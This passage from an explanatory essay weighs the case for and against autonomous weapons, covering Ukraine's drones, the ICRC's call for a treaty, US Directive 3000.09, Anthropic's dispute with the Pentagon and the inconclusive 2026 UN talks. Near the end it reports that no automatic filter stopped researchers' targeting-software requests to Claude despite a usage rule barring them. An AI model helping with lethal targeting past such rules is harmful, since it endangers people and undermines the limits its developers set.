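**Open search for people.** Every premise holds here, though the argument would be almost as strong without the premise about changing conditions. Even a recogniser that detects everything in a picture can't identify who is a fighter, as the earlier example of men with rifles showed.

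### The military case, as Ukraine makes it

In a country under invasion, jamming may cut the link to every piloted drone near a valuable target, so that no analyst can check the target remotely. Soldiers then have to use artillery, walk closer or let the target survive and fire again. A drone that searches for targets on its own with a 5% error rate could well harm fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the same village, and it would put fewer Ukrainian soldiers at risk. Rules that only one side obeys could also help the invader, and CSIS's account of the V2U suggests that Russia is already using a drone that searches on its own.

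Marks makes the general case for deterrence, but Ukraine's case rests more on survival. Hoskins accepts much of Ukraine's case despite his doubts about supervision. He told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible", and that this will always clash with international law to some extent.

Ukraine's interceptor drones are its most persuasive example. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95% with AI assistance and says the interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial kills, which saves expensive air defence missiles. The 95% is an upper figure, and the report doesn't state how it was tested, so it may not be typical. But the task resembles missile defence. The targets are mostly uncrewed, and civil airliners have not flown over Ukraine since February 2022. If an interceptor attacks another drone by mistake, usually only a drone is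 lost. More autonomy here would endanger civilians much less than it would over a road.

The case is weaker for weapons that target people. Reports of the trial near Bakhmut rest on Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi's account alone. He said ten quadcopters flew without any link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, operators who flew in afterwards found that the drones had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and one truck.

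If the account is accurate, the drones didn't need to recognise a fighter, because whoever launched them had decided that everybody in the area was one. That decision could have been reasonable on a stretch of front that civilians had long since left, and in that sense the user could foresee the effects. But it gave no protection to soldiers who were wounded or wanted to surrender. The argument against autonomous attacks on people therefore still partly holds, even in the most favourable location.

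Ukraine's own rules allow less autonomy than the strongest version of its case would justify. The defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the prohibition's scope is unclear. Ukraine was also among the states that supported or were open to an international protocol on such weapons, Шподарева reports, citing The Guardian.

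The comparison with artillery is the best argument against a total ban. But a commander who orders a barrage has chosen the place and knows roughly how the shells will scatter, while one who sends a drone to search a district hasn't chosen the target and may not know how the recogniser will behave there. Fewer casualties on average would be a strong reason to prefer the drone, but only if they had been measured in conditions like those of the attack.

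### What institutions have concluded

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, comes closest to adopting the argument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the requirement that users foresee a weapon's effects. The ban on targeting people applies however predictable the weapon is, which fits the case where even a perfect recogniser would lack the facts it needs.

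The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the UN talks that November, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over force. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the same position before the UN Security Council on 24 November, according to the ICRC (2026). The phrase is open to dispute because a pilot who marks a tank and an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds could both claim to have control.

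The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a system works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or get input from an operator. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

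On paper, the directive addresses much of the argument for restriction. It calls for known operating conditions and tests against countermeasures, and its rules are looser for missile defence than for open search. In practice, though, testers can try only the countermeasures they think of, and the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost most of its staff. The directive also doesn't set a maximum error rate or define how much human judgement is "appropriate", so its protection depends heavily on the officials who apply it.

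In early 2026, during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". As quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Anthropic's objection is to current reliability, so better systems could one day be acceptable. The objection also concerns large general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether a small detector with a narrow task is reliable enough.

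Transformer compares the problem with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work only in carefully mapped places, and only after years of data collection and testing under human supervision. Even so, the taxis have an easier task than military systems, because other drivers rarely try to make them crash.

Dorsey describes the dispute with the Pentagon as having grown into a confrontation over who decides the limits of military AI. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But a developer may know more about how its models fail, and a government's authority doesn't make those models more reliable. Anthropic repeated its judgement in November after the Vals study, whose results it called unacceptable, and IBTimes UK reports that it promised further safeguards. Anthropic's rules had barred the use of Claude for targeting software since October,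 according to NDTV, but no automatic filter blocked any of the researchers' requests.

Governments have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

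The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before, Anews reports.

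The experts could make more progress by considering each use separately than by arguing over autonomy as a whole. Navies that rely on automatic missile defence have a reason to resist a general ban, but not a ban limited to drones that search for people. A treaty could exempt ship defence, limit the time and area in which weapons may search for vehicles, and prohibit weapons that select people as targets. Compliance would remain difficult to verify because a software update can turn a drone that follows a marked target into one that searches for its own.
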